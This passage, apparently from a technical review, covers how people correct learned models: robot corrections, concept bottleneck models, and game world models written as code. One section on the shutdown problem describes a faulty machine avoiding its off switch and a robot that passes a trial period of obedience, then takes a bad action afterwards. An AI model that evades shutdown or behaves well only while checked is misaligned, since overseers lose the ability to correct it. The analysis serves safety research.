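Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). They reported no significant difference in whether the robot completed the task as they wanted, which is unsurprising because the method can't teach the robot a missing feature. Ten of the 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers chose the goals. With so few participants, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the method does no harm when the model is adequate.

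Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from a low β whether a feature is missing or the assumption about how people behave is wrong. With more hypotheses, a wrong one is also more likely to fit any single correction. This complicates Milli and colleagues' advice to prefer too many features to too few. Extra features encourage obedience but can make it harder to notice what is still missing.

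### Finding out what is missing

Later work tries to determine the type of fault as well as detect it. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes between features the robot lacks and features it has learned but that fail in new surroundings. A person teaches the robot a missing feature, while the algorithm repairs a poorly learned one with more training examples.

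*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers demonstrations in which a cup is carried past a laptop at widely varying distances. The person may not care about the distance, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot can't determine which from the demonstrations, so it displays a message that it is uncertain about this feature and requests new ones. In a simulation and a user study with a real arm, targeted requests recovered people's goals significantly better than random requests or passive data collection. The robot can ask only about features on its list of candidates.

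A person can also correct a robot by changing the scene instead of the robot's movement. Pulling an arm away from a laptop changes its posture, its path length and its distance from the table edge, any of which could be the reason for the correction. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) keeps the movement fixed and lets the person move the laptop. When there was a cup beside the laptop, none of the models could learn that only the laptop mattered from corrections to the robot's movement, but one learned it from changes to the scene. The researchers generated the corrections themselves and have not yet tested the method with users.

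### Combining overrides with evidence

The arm that Bobu and colleagues used moves when someone pushes it, whatever the value of q, because q affects only what the arm learns. Other models could also apply a correction to the current case at once and record it separately as evidence for future cases. Their answers may then be inconsistent, because related questions may still get answers based on the old belief. If the correction is wrong, the corrected answer will stay wrong until someone removes the correction.

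For shutdown, Carey proposes a small, separate module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system has serious errors. In the earlier game, requiring the machine to obey the switch makes the average result positive again, at 0.9, because the person orders the safe action and switches off any machine that takes the risky one. But the module also obeys mistaken commands, and a faulty machine may find a way to avoid the switch. A large reward for shutting down makes working machines shut down as well as faulty ones. Another approach, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls indifference, adjusts the rewards so that the machine gains nothing by preventing shutdown. In Carey's simple version, this approach failed if the machine got even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch.

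Designers could limit when the override applies. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable shutdown behaviour may vary with them. Such a limit could keep the toddler from stopping the car, but an error in recognising the circumstances could disable the switch when an adult needs it.

Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain them. In their simulations, the robot obeyed ten orders, then began to act on its own inferences only if the model passed the check. This improved results when features were missing from the model and did no harm otherwise. But during the trial, the robot carries out every mistaken order. The check can also miss errors. In a counterexample from Carey, the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the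 same, so the robot appears to predict every order correctly, then takes the bad action once the trial ends.

A designer could also cap the model's confidence. If the cap is 95%, one objection from a person who is right 90% of the time lowers the model's confidence from the cap to 68%, and a second independent objection lowers it to 19%. The cap makes a confidently wrong model easier to correct, but it discards evidence for claims that deserve more than 95% confidence. If a claim deserved 99.9%, two such objections should lower confidence in it to about 92%, but the capped model would reject the claim.

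## Does uncertainty about concepts make corrections more effective?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the answer, such as its species, from those concepts. Someone who sees that the answer is wrong may not know the right one, but may still be able to correct a concept. For example, a walker who can't name a bird's species can often see that its wings are black, and can correct the model's prediction of wing colour.

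### Correcting one concept

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built CBMs from ordinary image networks. They resized one layer to have one unit for each concept and trained each unit to match people's labels for that concept. One of their tests used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts. A correction takes four steps:

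1. The first part of the network gives each concept a score in log-odds, so −1 means a probability of 27% and +1 means 73%.
2. The second part uses the concepts to give each species a probability.
3. A person sees that the bird has black wings, although the model gave "black wings" only 27%, and replaces that value with "yes".
4. The second part runs again with the new value, and the predicted species may change.

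In some of these CBMs, the second part receives scores instead of probabilities. No score corresponds to exactly 100%, so for "yes" Koh and colleagues entered the 95th percentile of the concept's scores in the training data, and for "no" they entered the 5th percentile.

Their most accurate CBM misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for a similar network trained without concepts. It got only 3.1% of the 112 concepts wrong, but that is still three or four mistakes per photograph. In a second test, on knee X-rays, correcting two of ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

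### Which concept to check first

Checking all 112 concepts for every photograph is tedious, so it matters which ones a person corrects first. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of choosing the order. The simplest starts with the concept whose probability is closest to 50%. On CUB, this order halved the species error after 12 corrections, whereas a random order took 43. After 20 corrections, the error had fallen by more than 16 percentage points with the most uncertain concepts first and by less than 4 in random order.

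These counts include checks of concepts that were already right, which helps explain the difference. If 5% of concepts are wrong, 43 random checks find about two mistakes. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, a concept at 52% is wrong 48% of the time and one at 97% is wrong 3% of the time, so checking the first is 16 times as likely to find a mistake. But checking the least certain concepts first leaves confident mistakes until last. Shin and colleagues also tried an ideal order that started with the largest errors, and it did exceptionally well on every data set. Nobody could use it in practice, because it requires knowing the true values.

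Checking the most uncertain concepts first had a smaller advantage when each check covered a group of related concepts, as when a person names the wing colour instead of answering a separate question about each colour. Checking the most uncertain groups first halved the error after 7 of the 28 groups, compared with 11 in random order.

A concept can be uncertain and still make no difference to the answer. Another of the rules therefore ranks each concept by how much a check is expected to change the answer:

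(1 − p) × KL(answer if "no" ‖ current answer) + p × KL(answer if "yes" ‖ current answer)

Here p is the concept's current probability, and KL measures how much two distributions differ, as it does in variational continual learning. On SkinCon, a set of skin images, this rule worked best, although its lead over random order was smaller than the gains on CUB. With 112 concepts, the rule needs 226 runs of the second part of the network, but these usually cost far less than an expert's time.

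### Spreading a correction

If a person tells an ordinary CBM that a bird is mainly yellow, the predicted probability of a yellow crown stays the same. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) changed this in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* by giving the concept scores a joint distribution, a multivariate normal (a bell curve in many dimensions). For each photograph, their model predicts a mean score for every concept and a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each score is and how the scores vary together.

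Let S be the concepts that a person corrects and R the remaining ones. Write μ for the predicted means, Σ for the covariance matrix and s for the corrected scores. The distribution for the remaining concepts then has

new mean = μ_R + Σ_RS × Σ_SS⁻¹ × (s − μ_S)

new covariance = Σ_RR − Σ_RS × Σ_SS⁻¹ × Σ_SR

The first formula moves each remaining score in proportion to the size of the correction and to the score's covariance with the corrected concepts. The second removes the uncertainty that the correction resolved.

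Suppose that "mainly yellow" and "yellow crown" both have a mean score of −1 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. A person confirms that the bird is mainly yellow, which sets the first score to +1. The second score then has

mean = −1 + 0.8 × (1 − (−1)) = 0.6

variance = 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

The probability of a yellow crown, averaged over the possible scores, rises from about 30% to about 64%, so one correction has changed the estimates for two concepts.

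The value of +1 is only for illustration. Vandenhirtz and colleagues choose the score that makes the person's statement most probable while staying within the model's 99% confidence region. For a single concept, this moves the score by 2.58 standard deviations, so the first score would go to 1.58 and the second to 1.06. The older method of entering the 95th percentile can move related concepts the wrong way. If the model already gives a concept a score of 3 and the 95th percentile is 2, confirming the concept lowers its score by 1, and the scores of positively correlated concepts fall too.

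### When a correlation misleads

Suppose this bird is mainly yellow but has a dark crown. The original score of −1 for "yellow crown" was right, and the person's accurate correction of the first concept has made the second wrong. A mistaken correction would spread in the same way. The model's stated uncertainty does not reveal these errors, because the formula for the new covariance does not contain s. The variance falls to 0.36 whatever score the person enters and whether or not the correlation applies to this bird.

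*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a small effect of this kind on AwA2, a collection of animal photographs. The first few corrections to a stochastic CBM made its concept predictions slightly worse on average, before further corrections improved them. Misleading correlations are one possible cause, but the paper does not test for them.

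CUB may make spreading corrections between concepts look more reliable than it is. Its original concept labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority label for its species, and later researchers did the same. Shin and colleagues point out that most black terns in CUB have black underparts but some have white ones. Majority voting labels the underparts of all of them black. When a CBM was given the true colour for a black tern with white underparts, it could predict the wrong species, and a correction helped only if it changed white to black. A stochastic CBM trained on such labels also learns stronger correlations between concepts than real birds have, and the test labels exaggerate the correlations in the same way.

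Vandenhirtz and colleagues suggest that a person could correct a misleading correlation by editing the covariance matrix, but they did not try it. One version of their model uses a single matrix for all photographs, so an edit would apply to every photograph. The other calculates a new matrix for each photograph, so an edit would affect only that one. The entries also constrain one another. If two concepts each have a correlation of 0.8 with a third, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.28. To set it to zero, an editor would also have to change at least one of the other two correlations. The rows in a Bayesian network's tables don't constrain one another, so they are easier to edit one at a time.

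### What the correlations add

The table shows Vandenhirtz and colleagues' results on CUB before any corrections, averaged over ten training runs. Calibration error is the average gap between a concept's predicted probability and how often the concept was present.

| | Concepts right | Species right | Calibration error | Relative time to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 95.0% | 67.7% | 2.4% | 1 |
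| Concept embedding model | 95.1% | 69.6% | 3.3% | 1 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 95.3% | 69.2% | 2.7% | 15 |
| Stochastic CBM, one matrix | 95.0% | 68.2% | 2.3% | 1 |
| Stochastic CBM, matrix per photograph | 95.2% | 69.9% | 1.9% | 1 |

A concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number. An autoregressive CBM predicts the concepts in a fixed order, using the earlier ones to predict each later one, which makes it slow. All five models took about the same time to train. The best three models differ in species accuracy by about as much as accuracy varies between training runs, so the main gains before correction are in calibration and, compared with the autoregressive model, in speed.

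The stochastic CBMs improved faster than the other models, especially over the first few corrections. The autoregressive CBM caught up only when nearly all the concepts had been corrected, which few people would have time to do. Correcting the most uncertain concepts first worked much better than a random order, but the stochastic CBMs also did best when the order was random. The explicit distribution therefore helped in two ways, by showing which concept to check and by carrying each correction over to related concepts.

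Calibration was much worse on an artificial data set in which the concepts were hard to predict. The stochastic CBM with a matrix for each input got 62% of those concepts right and had a calibration error of 15.6%, slightly worse than the autoregressive model's 13.5%. The matrix also grows quickly with the number of concepts, from 6,328 distinct entries for 112 concepts to 398,278 for the 892 concepts in the largest test, where stochastic CBMs still did best.

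Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) showed in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* that an existing CBM can gain most of these benefits without full retraining. They kept the CBM's weights fixed and trained only a small module that predicts the covariance matrix. The third column of their CUB results table shows species accuracy averaged over the whole correction process, from no corrections to all 112.

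| | Species right, no corrections | Average over all stages of correction | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 67.4% | 95.5% | 2.0 hours |
| Stochastic CBM | 65.5% | 96.7% | 2.3 hours |
| Added matrix | 68.4% | 96.8% | 12 minutes |
| Added matrix, trained with simulated corrections | 68.2% | 97.0% | 3.9 hours |

The 12 minutes do not include training the original CBM. The stochastic CBM here also scored below the 68.2% that Vandenhirtz and colleagues reported for the same type of model, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of the added matrix. Over the first few corrections, the version with 12 minutes of training did worse than the stochastic CBM. Hoffmann and colleagues tested only on CUB.

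Switching the module off restores the original CBM's predictions exactly. A hospital with an approved CBM could therefore keep its approved predictions and use the matrix only when a doctor makes a correction.

A covariance matrix can represent only straight-line relationships between scores, so it can't express a rule such as "the third marking is present when exactly one of the other two is", for the same reason that an additive model can't represent the alarm with two switches. Energy-based CBMs, which Xu, Qin and colleagues introduced in 2024, can represent more complicated relationships. As Marcou and colleagues describe them, these models use one function to score how well an input, a set of concepts and an answer fit together. Combinations that fit better have lower energy and get more probability. A person's correction rules out every combination that contradicts it, which can change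 both the answer and the other concepts. However, a person can no longer look up the relationship between two concepts as a single number.

### People who are unsure

In all these experiments, the corrections came from the data sets' labels, so the simulated person was never unsure. Koh and colleagues called their CUB results optimistic for this reason. Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that people's corrections are sometimes wrong and that their method does not account for this. They cite work by Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023) on including people's uncertainty in concept corrections.

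This is simple to do with a normal distribution. The model can treat +1 as a measurement of the first score with some error, instead of setting the score to +1. The formulas stay the same except that the variance of that error, v, is added to Σ_SS. The table applies this to the two correlated concepts.

| Report on the first concept | First score: mean, variance | Second score: mean, variance |
|---|---|---|
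| No report | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| +1, certain (v = 0) | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.36 |
| +1, unsure (v = 1) | 0, 0.5 | −0.2, 0.68 |
| +1, very unsure (v = 9) | −0.8, 0.9 | −0.84, 0.94 |

An uncertain report now has a smaller effect on both concepts and leaves more uncertainty about them. Someone still has to choose v, which raises the same problem as deciding how reliable a reviewer is.

When the person making corrections can't see the relevant part of the bird, a common practice is to record the concept as "no". Shin and colleagues tested this on photographs where the CBM had already predicted every concept correctly. The species error kept rising as concepts were corrected, and ended more than seven times as high as it began. Recording "no" had replaced correct predictions with false ones, because a tern whose wings are hidden may still have black wings. Koh and colleagues avoided this by correcting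 only concepts that were visible in the photograph. A correction tool therefore needs a way to enter "can't tell" that leaves the model's own probability in place.

### Changing only the stated uncertainty

A person may also suspect that a prediction is unreliable without knowing what to replace it with. In *ReCBM*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a CBM that can use this kind of feedback. For each concept it stores a probability p and a separate uncertainty u between 0 and 1. It also learns which concepts tend to occur together, which imply others and which exclude each other.

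The model repeatedly adjusts each concept by

new p = p + δ × r × g × (q − p)

Here q is the probability implied by the related concepts, and uncertain concepts have little influence on it. The factor g increases with the amount of evidence from related concepts, δ is a learned step size, and r is larger when the concept itself is uncertain. Suppose p is 0.1 and the related concepts supply 3 units of evidence for the concept and 1 against. Then q is 0.75 and g is 0.8. If δ × r is 0.5, the new p is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.1) = 0.36. A final step preserves confident predictions that have little support from other concepts.

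Sui and colleagues tested whether uncertainty alone could help. They reversed half of the sampled concept predictions, then set u to 1 for a growing share of these wrong predictions without changing their probabilities. Concept accuracy and answer accuracy both rose on all three data sets (CUB, images of white blood cells, and artificial records of computer logins). The paper's appendix describes a different procedure, in which the researchers also set u to 0 for some correct predictions that had been uncertain. The model received no corrected values in either version.

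The test was easier than real use would be. In the first procedure, every prediction marked as unreliable was wrong. A person who knew that a yes-or-no prediction was wrong would also know the right value and could enter it. Training had also included reversed concepts with maximum uncertainty. A harder test would mark some correct predictions as unreliable too, since people sometimes suspect predictions that are right.

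Another test in the paper set some concepts to a probability of 50% with maximum uncertainty, so the model had to fill them in. Averaged over the three data sets and all shares of missing concepts, ReCBM got 86.6% of the concepts right, while the best of five other CBMs got 64.7%. ReCBM got 73.7% of the answers right, compared with 70.5% for the best other model. The smaller gain in answers makes sense, because ReCBM infers the missing concepts from the remaining ones, and the second parts of the other models could also use those remaining concepts.

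On CUB, the relationships could replace only 13 of the 112 concepts with no loss in concept or species performance on the validation data, but 48 if each measure was allowed to fall by up to 10%.

The strongest evidence that uncertainty matters comes from a test in which Sui and colleagues reversed half of the blood-cell concepts. The full model got 76.0% of its answers right. This fell to 14.7% when every concept could influence the others regardless of its uncertainty, close to the 13.9% measured without any relationships between concepts. Spreading evidence between concepts therefore barely improved accuracy unless the model discounted the uncertain ones.

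The researchers also tested how well marking bad edits as unreliable protects against them. They started with correctly classified images, reversed one, three or five influential concepts, and tested the same edits marked as reliable (u = 0) and as unreliable (u = 1). The table shows how often the answer changed to the most probable alternative.

| Concepts reversed | CUB, marked reliable | CUB, marked unreliable | Blood cells, marked reliable | Blood cells, marked unreliable |
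|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4% | 5.3% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 48.6% | 16.1% | 97.0% | 20.9% |
| 5 | 80.1% | 29.7% | 100.0% | 84.7% |

The mark reduced the effect of bad edits in every case, but five edits on a blood-cell image usually changed the answer even when the model was told to give them no trust. Under Bayes' rule, edits given no trust would have no effect.

### Making a correction last

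If a CBM misses the black wings of every tern, a person has to correct each photograph separately, because correcting a concept does not change the model. Vandenhirtz and colleagues describe a method by Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023) that stores earlier corrections in a memory and automatically reapplies them to similar inputs. The memory is separate from the network, so deleting a stored correction does not require retraining.

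Reusing a correction on similar inputs can introduce errors, because those inputs may not share the original mistake. Suppose a person changes "black underparts" to "no" for one white-bellied tern, and the memory applies this change to 100 similar photographs. If 20 show white-bellied birds that the model had misclassified and 80 show black-bellied birds that it had classified correctly, the change corrects 20 predictions but makes the other 80 wrong. The model's uncertainty could limit the damage if the memory changed only concepts with probabilities near 50%, but it would then miss white-bellied birds that the model had confidently misclassified.

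Retraining the first part of the network on the corrected photographs could also make the correction last, but it would change the weights used for all other birds.

### Do answers depend only on the named concepts?

Correcting concepts works only if the answer depends on what the concepts' names describe. Suppose all the warblers and finches in a collection have yellow crowns. A CBM that passes probabilities to its second part could learn to give "yellow crown" 91% for warblers and 97% for finches. The second part can use this difference to tell the birds apart, even though both have yellow crowns. This is leakage, which means that a concept's value carries information its name does not describe. When a person confirms the yellow crown and sets the value to 100%, that information is lost and the answer may get worse.

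Koh and colleagues saw this pattern in an X-ray model they had trained with little weight on concept accuracy. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error. On SkinCon, Shin and colleagues found that corrections raised the average error whenever the second part had learned from predicted concepts instead of true ones. They suspected the causes were leakage and an incomplete list of concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues noticed another sign on a set of everyday images, where the concept embedding model had the lowest concept accuracy of five models, at 85.1%, but the highest answer accuracy, at 72.2%.

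The usual fix is to pass on only "yes" or "no", as stochastic CBMs do. This removes the difference between 91% and 97%, but it also loses useful information when the list of concepts is incomplete. Marcou and colleagues measured this loss by cutting CUB's concepts from 112 to 22 and AwA2's from 85 to 9. Their residual stochastic CBM, from October 2026, adds 20 unnamed variables to the concepts' covariance matrix, so correcting a named concept can also change the unnamed variables through the same two formulas.

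| Answers right before corrections | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic CBM | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic CBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

The last row helps show whether answers come only from the named concepts. On AwA2, the residual model was right 91.8% of the time, while a linear classifier given the correct values of all nine concepts reached only 76.2%. Since the residual model's second part is also linear, much of its accuracy must come from the unnamed variables.

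Correcting the named concepts gives a more direct test. Marcou and colleagues trained one version with 500 unnamed variables on the reduced CUB data, and its accuracy hardly changed however many concepts they corrected. The concept predictions improved normally, so someone reading them would have seen the corrections take effect while the predicted species stayed the same. The researchers solved this by also penalizing wrong answers during training when all the named concepts were set to their true values. With this penalty, corrections greatly improved accuracy for models with 20 and 500 unnamed variables, and the one with 20 reached more than 90% once every named concept was correct.

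Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always a fault. Marcou and colleagues cite Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) for the concern that extra capacity can make a CBM harder to interpret and correct. They also cite *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), which separates harmful leakage from a benign kind that adds information while leaving corrections effective. The residual model with the penalty fits the benign description, since correcting its concepts still changes its answers. But a person has no way to recognise an error in one of its unnamed variables. The covariance matrix shows which named concepts the variable tends to vary with, but those relationships differ from one photograph to the next.

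## Can models learned as programs be read and repaired?

A model written as code has names for all its variables and stated conditions for its rules, unlike a residual CBM. Someone who has played a video game can read "if the player touches a skull, the player dies" and judge whether it is true.

Researchers have mostly tested such models on games. The model, called a world model, predicts the next state of the game from earlier states and the player's action, and a planner uses these predictions to choose actions. Some world models are deterministic, while others are probabilistic programs, which make random choices and so define a probability distribution over what could happen.

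### Writing, scoring and revising a rule

Systems that learn a world model as code usually repeat four steps:

1. A language model receives some observations and writes one or more candidate programs.
2. The system runs each program on recorded situations and compares its predictions with what happened.
3. The system keeps the best program, or gives each program a weight.
4. The language model receives the failed predictions and writes a revised program.

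Suppose the first observations show a player walking across an open floor. The language model might write this rule for the player's horizontal position:

```
def next_x(player, action, walls):
    if action == "RIGHT":
        return player.x + 1
    return player.x
```

The player then stands at x = 2 with a wall on the right. The rule predicts x = 3, but the player stays at 2. A revised rule checks for the wall:

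```
def next_x(player, action, walls):
    blocked = (player.x + 1, player.y) in walls
    if action == "RIGHT" and not blocked:
        return player.x + 1
    return player.x
```

The example simplifies one from *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026). If the player has never walked right from x = 2, replacing "not blocked" with "player.x != 2" would also match every observation so far, but that rule would fail at the next wall. A person can tell the two repairs apart by reading them, while the score can't distinguish them until more data arrive.

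### Hundreds of small programs

A single program for a whole game soon becomes hard to write correctly. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to write hundreds of short Python programs, each covering one small regularity. In one program for Montezuma's Revenge, a player who stands on a conveyor belt and presses nothing moves left at speed 1. Another gives the vertical speeds in a jump to the right as −6, −7, −4, 0, 2, 6 and 9.

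To produce these programs, the system describes a short stretch of play in words. GPT-4o suggests causes for each change, such as contact with a ladder, and then turns each cause into a function. The system reads the function as a probability distribution. If the function sets a speed to −2, most of the probability goes to −2 and a little goes to every other value. If its condition does not hold, all values are equally likely. The model then multiplies the distributions:

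P(next value) ∝ p₁(next value)^θ₁ × p₂(next value)^θ₂ × …

Each p is one program's distribution, and each θ is that program's weight. Dividing by the total over all possible values makes the probabilities sum to one. The model computes a separate distribution for each property of each object, such as a player's horizontal speed.

Suppose program A makes a player who presses LEFT move at −2, and program B stops a player who touches a wall. The percentages are invented and apply to a player who presses LEFT while touching a wall.

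| | Speed −2 | Speed 0 | Speed +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A alone | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Program B alone | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Both, with weights of 1 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Both, with a weight of 2 for B | 11% | 88% | 1% |

An algorithm chooses the weights that make the observed play most probable, with a penalty on large weights. It then deletes every program with a weight below 0.01, and repeats the process when new observations arrive. A weight sets how much a program's distribution counts, not how likely the program is to be true. A weight of 2, for example, makes B's distribution count twice. The model gives probabilities for what happens next, but not for rival sets of rules.

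### Removing or rewriting one program

The product turns into a sum when one compares two possible values, a and b:

ln [P(a) / P(b)] = θ₁ × ln [p₁(a) / p₁(b)] + θ₂ × ln [p₂(a) / p₂(b)] + …

A program adds zero when its condition does not hold. Deleting a program therefore changes the next-step prediction only where its condition holds, and only for the property it sets, much as editing one range of a GAM curve affects only the patients in that range. Rewriting a program can affect even fewer cases. Program B is wrong for a player who touches a wall on the right and walks away to the left. If an editor changes its condition to "touching a wall on the left", the prediction for that case depends on program A alone, which gives −2 a probability of 80%.

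However, several programs may express the same rule, because the language model writes them from many stretches of play. Suppose three copies of program A, each with a weight of 1/3, together give −2 a probability of 80%. Deleting one copy lowers that probability to 67%, and deleting two lowers it to 50%. An editor who finds one wrong program would have to search for its near-duplicates, and refitting the weights could strengthen any that remained.

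Programs also interact over time. The planner feeds each predicted state back into the model, so a wrongly predicted speed can put the player next to a skull three steps later, where an unrelated program predicts death. An edit that changes one property at the next step can affect every later prediction in a plan.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues made two choices to keep the programs separate. First, every program reads the history of the game directly rather than relying on a shared latent variable such as "how long the player has been falling", because adding such a variable would change the input to every program. Second, the model treats an object's properties as independent, given the history. This second choice can make predictions wrong. If a ball is equally likely to go up and left or down and right, the model assigns 25% to each of the four combinations, including two that never happen.

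A list of constraints rules out some impossible states, for example by requiring a player on a conveyor belt to have their feet level with the top of the belt. The planner succeeded in 5 of 9 attempts at Montezuma's Revenge with the constraints and 2 of 9 without them, although the model predicted the next state exactly only slightly more often (31% instead of 30%). With so few attempts, the planner's improvement could be due to chance, but it suggests that next-step accuracy alone may not show how useful a model is for planning.

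### How well PoE-World played

The researchers tested the system on Pong, Montezuma's Revenge and an altered version of each. The altered Pong has three balls and three opponents, and the altered Montezuma's Revenge has extra skulls and ladders in a new layout. The system learned from less than a minute of demonstration play in each original game, and then from at most 3,000 steps of its own play. The researchers gave it no demonstrations of the altered games.

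The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's when one side reaches 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, a positive score means the player collected the first key, which takes at least 100 actions. PPO is a standard method that learns by trial and error without a world model. WorldCoder is an earlier system that writes one program for the whole game.

| | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
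|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing actions | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World needed far less data than PPO, but it still lost at Pong by 12 points. The scores of 100 also overstate its performance, because the researchers ran the planner three times on each initial model and counted the repeats as training. On random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted 31% of next states exactly, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. It predicted 76% of the individual properties of moving objects, compared with 58% for WorldCoder.

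WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly around the map and fire bullets, which do not exist in the game. PoE-World's program had more than 4,000 lines. Each of its functions is short enough to read, but that does not mean anyone can follow the whole program.

### Rival rule sets and verbal advice

A system can instead keep several complete sets of rules and a probability for each. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language and Experience*, using a small language for describing simple games. A rule set T states what each coloured object is, what happens when two objects collide, and how a player scores, wins and loses. Five kinds of object already allow more than 10²⁰ rule sets, so the system keeps only 20 candidates at a time. It weighs them by

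P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

E is the player's experience and L is advice from an earlier player. The prior, P(T), favours rule sets with fewer rules. The system estimates P(E | T) by replaying each action 20 times under the candidate rules and counting how often the observed events occur. A language model estimates P(L | T), the probability that someone who believed T would write that advice.

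Suppose candidates with the rule "yellow kills the player" have half the total weight. A message to avoid yellow is nine times as probable under those candidates as under the others, so the rule's probability rises to 90%. The player then touches yellow and survives, which has a probability of 1% under the rule and 99% otherwise, so the rule's probability falls to about 8%. Anyone can find a rule's probability by adding up the weights of the candidates that contain it.

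A rule that appears in none of the 20 candidates effectively has a probability of zero. Unlike a zero in a table, that can change, because the system keeps proposing candidates with one rule changed. Advice also influences these proposals, but the paper's formula for accepting one compares only the posterior probabilities of the old and new rule sets. Unless another step corrects for this influence, the advice is partly counted twice.

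The researchers tested 120 people and the model on ten games. Some players had only their own experience, and others also had advice from an earlier human or model player. With human advice, the median human needed 2.25 attempts instead of 4, and the model needed 1.25 instead of 2.5. The table shows the average gain over experience alone, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how much of a game players completed with how fast they learned it.

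| | With human advice | With model-written advice |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Model players | 0.04 | 0.09 |

About 11% of the human messages contained errors. In one game, a message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous, and both the person and the model that received it avoided green blocks for the first three episodes. Other players touched them five times on average in those episodes. Such a warning is hard to correct with data because it discourages the action that would disprove it. The system cannot estimate how reliable an adviser is, and Colas and colleagues consider adding this ability a necessary next step.

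Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, modelled a related problem, in which the observations are unreliable. Children aged 7 to 10 had to open five boxes with 13 keys after an adult wrongly told them to match colours. The number on the key had to match the number of shapes on the box, and even the right key sometimes failed. In the model, if a rule predicts that a key will work, the key works with probability ρ, so each failure multiplies the rule's weight by 1 − ρ. One failure eliminates the rule if ρ is 1, but if ρ is 0.7, three failures leave it with 2.7% of its weight, relative to a rule that predicted the failures.

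About 66% of the children opened every box, but only 15% then applied the number rule to new boxes. A child can open all five by finding a key for each without learning the number rule, just as "player.x != 2" can match every recorded move. In another version of the model, a language model wrote the rules as code and revised them, starting from the false colour rule. GPT-5.2 reached the number rule in the trajectories that Qin and colleagues show. DeepSeek V3.2 did not find it even with a full description of the boxes.

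### Programs for what the player cannot see

In many tasks, part of the current state is hidden. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) learned four short programs for such tasks. The programs describe how the hidden state begins, how it changes, what the player observes and what reward follows. In a classic example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and listening reveals the correct door 85% of the time. The 85% is a single number in the observation program, so anyone who knew the true rate could edit it.

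The learning method gives little help in finding that number because it scores a program by coverage, the share of recorded outcomes to which the program gives a probability above zero. A program in which listening is right 50% of the time has the same coverage as one in which it is right 85% of the time, since both sounds are possible in each. But after two sounds from the left, the first program still gives "left" a probability of 50%, while the second gives it 97%. Curtis and colleagues chose coverage because other measures led to more overfitting and were harder for the language model to interpret, and they acknowledge that it rewards distributions that are too broad.

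When a program assigns zero probability to an observed outcome, the language model receives examples of the failure and writes a repair. The system started with ten human demonstrations. On seven simulated tasks, it matched or beat every baseline, including tables of counts and a language model that chose actions directly. A version that learned only from the demonstrations would walk into lava, because none of them showed that lava kills.

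The programs for how objects move covered all the recorded data, but those for starting positions did worse. In a task with a key and a locked door, the program for starting positions covered 88% of the training layouts on average but only 24% of the test layouts, so the player's initial belief gave no probability to many real layouts. A person might spot such a fault if the code lists particular positions where it should give a range.

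### Repairs after a contradiction

OPINE-World combines automatic repair with counts of how each action affects each type of object. When a prediction fails, the system stops the current plan, collects a few more examples, and has a language model rewrite the program until it reproduces every recorded step of the game. A second review periodically checks for code that depends on a particular layout, such as the "player.x != 2" repair.

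The counts show where the program may be missing a distinction. Suppose a player has tried to move right ten times. The probabilities in the table include one pseudo-count for each of the two effects. The last column gives the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that reaches 100% when both effects are equally likely.

| | Moved | Stayed | Probability of moving | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 6 | 4 | 58% | 98% |
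| No wall on the right | 6 | 0 | 88% | 54% |
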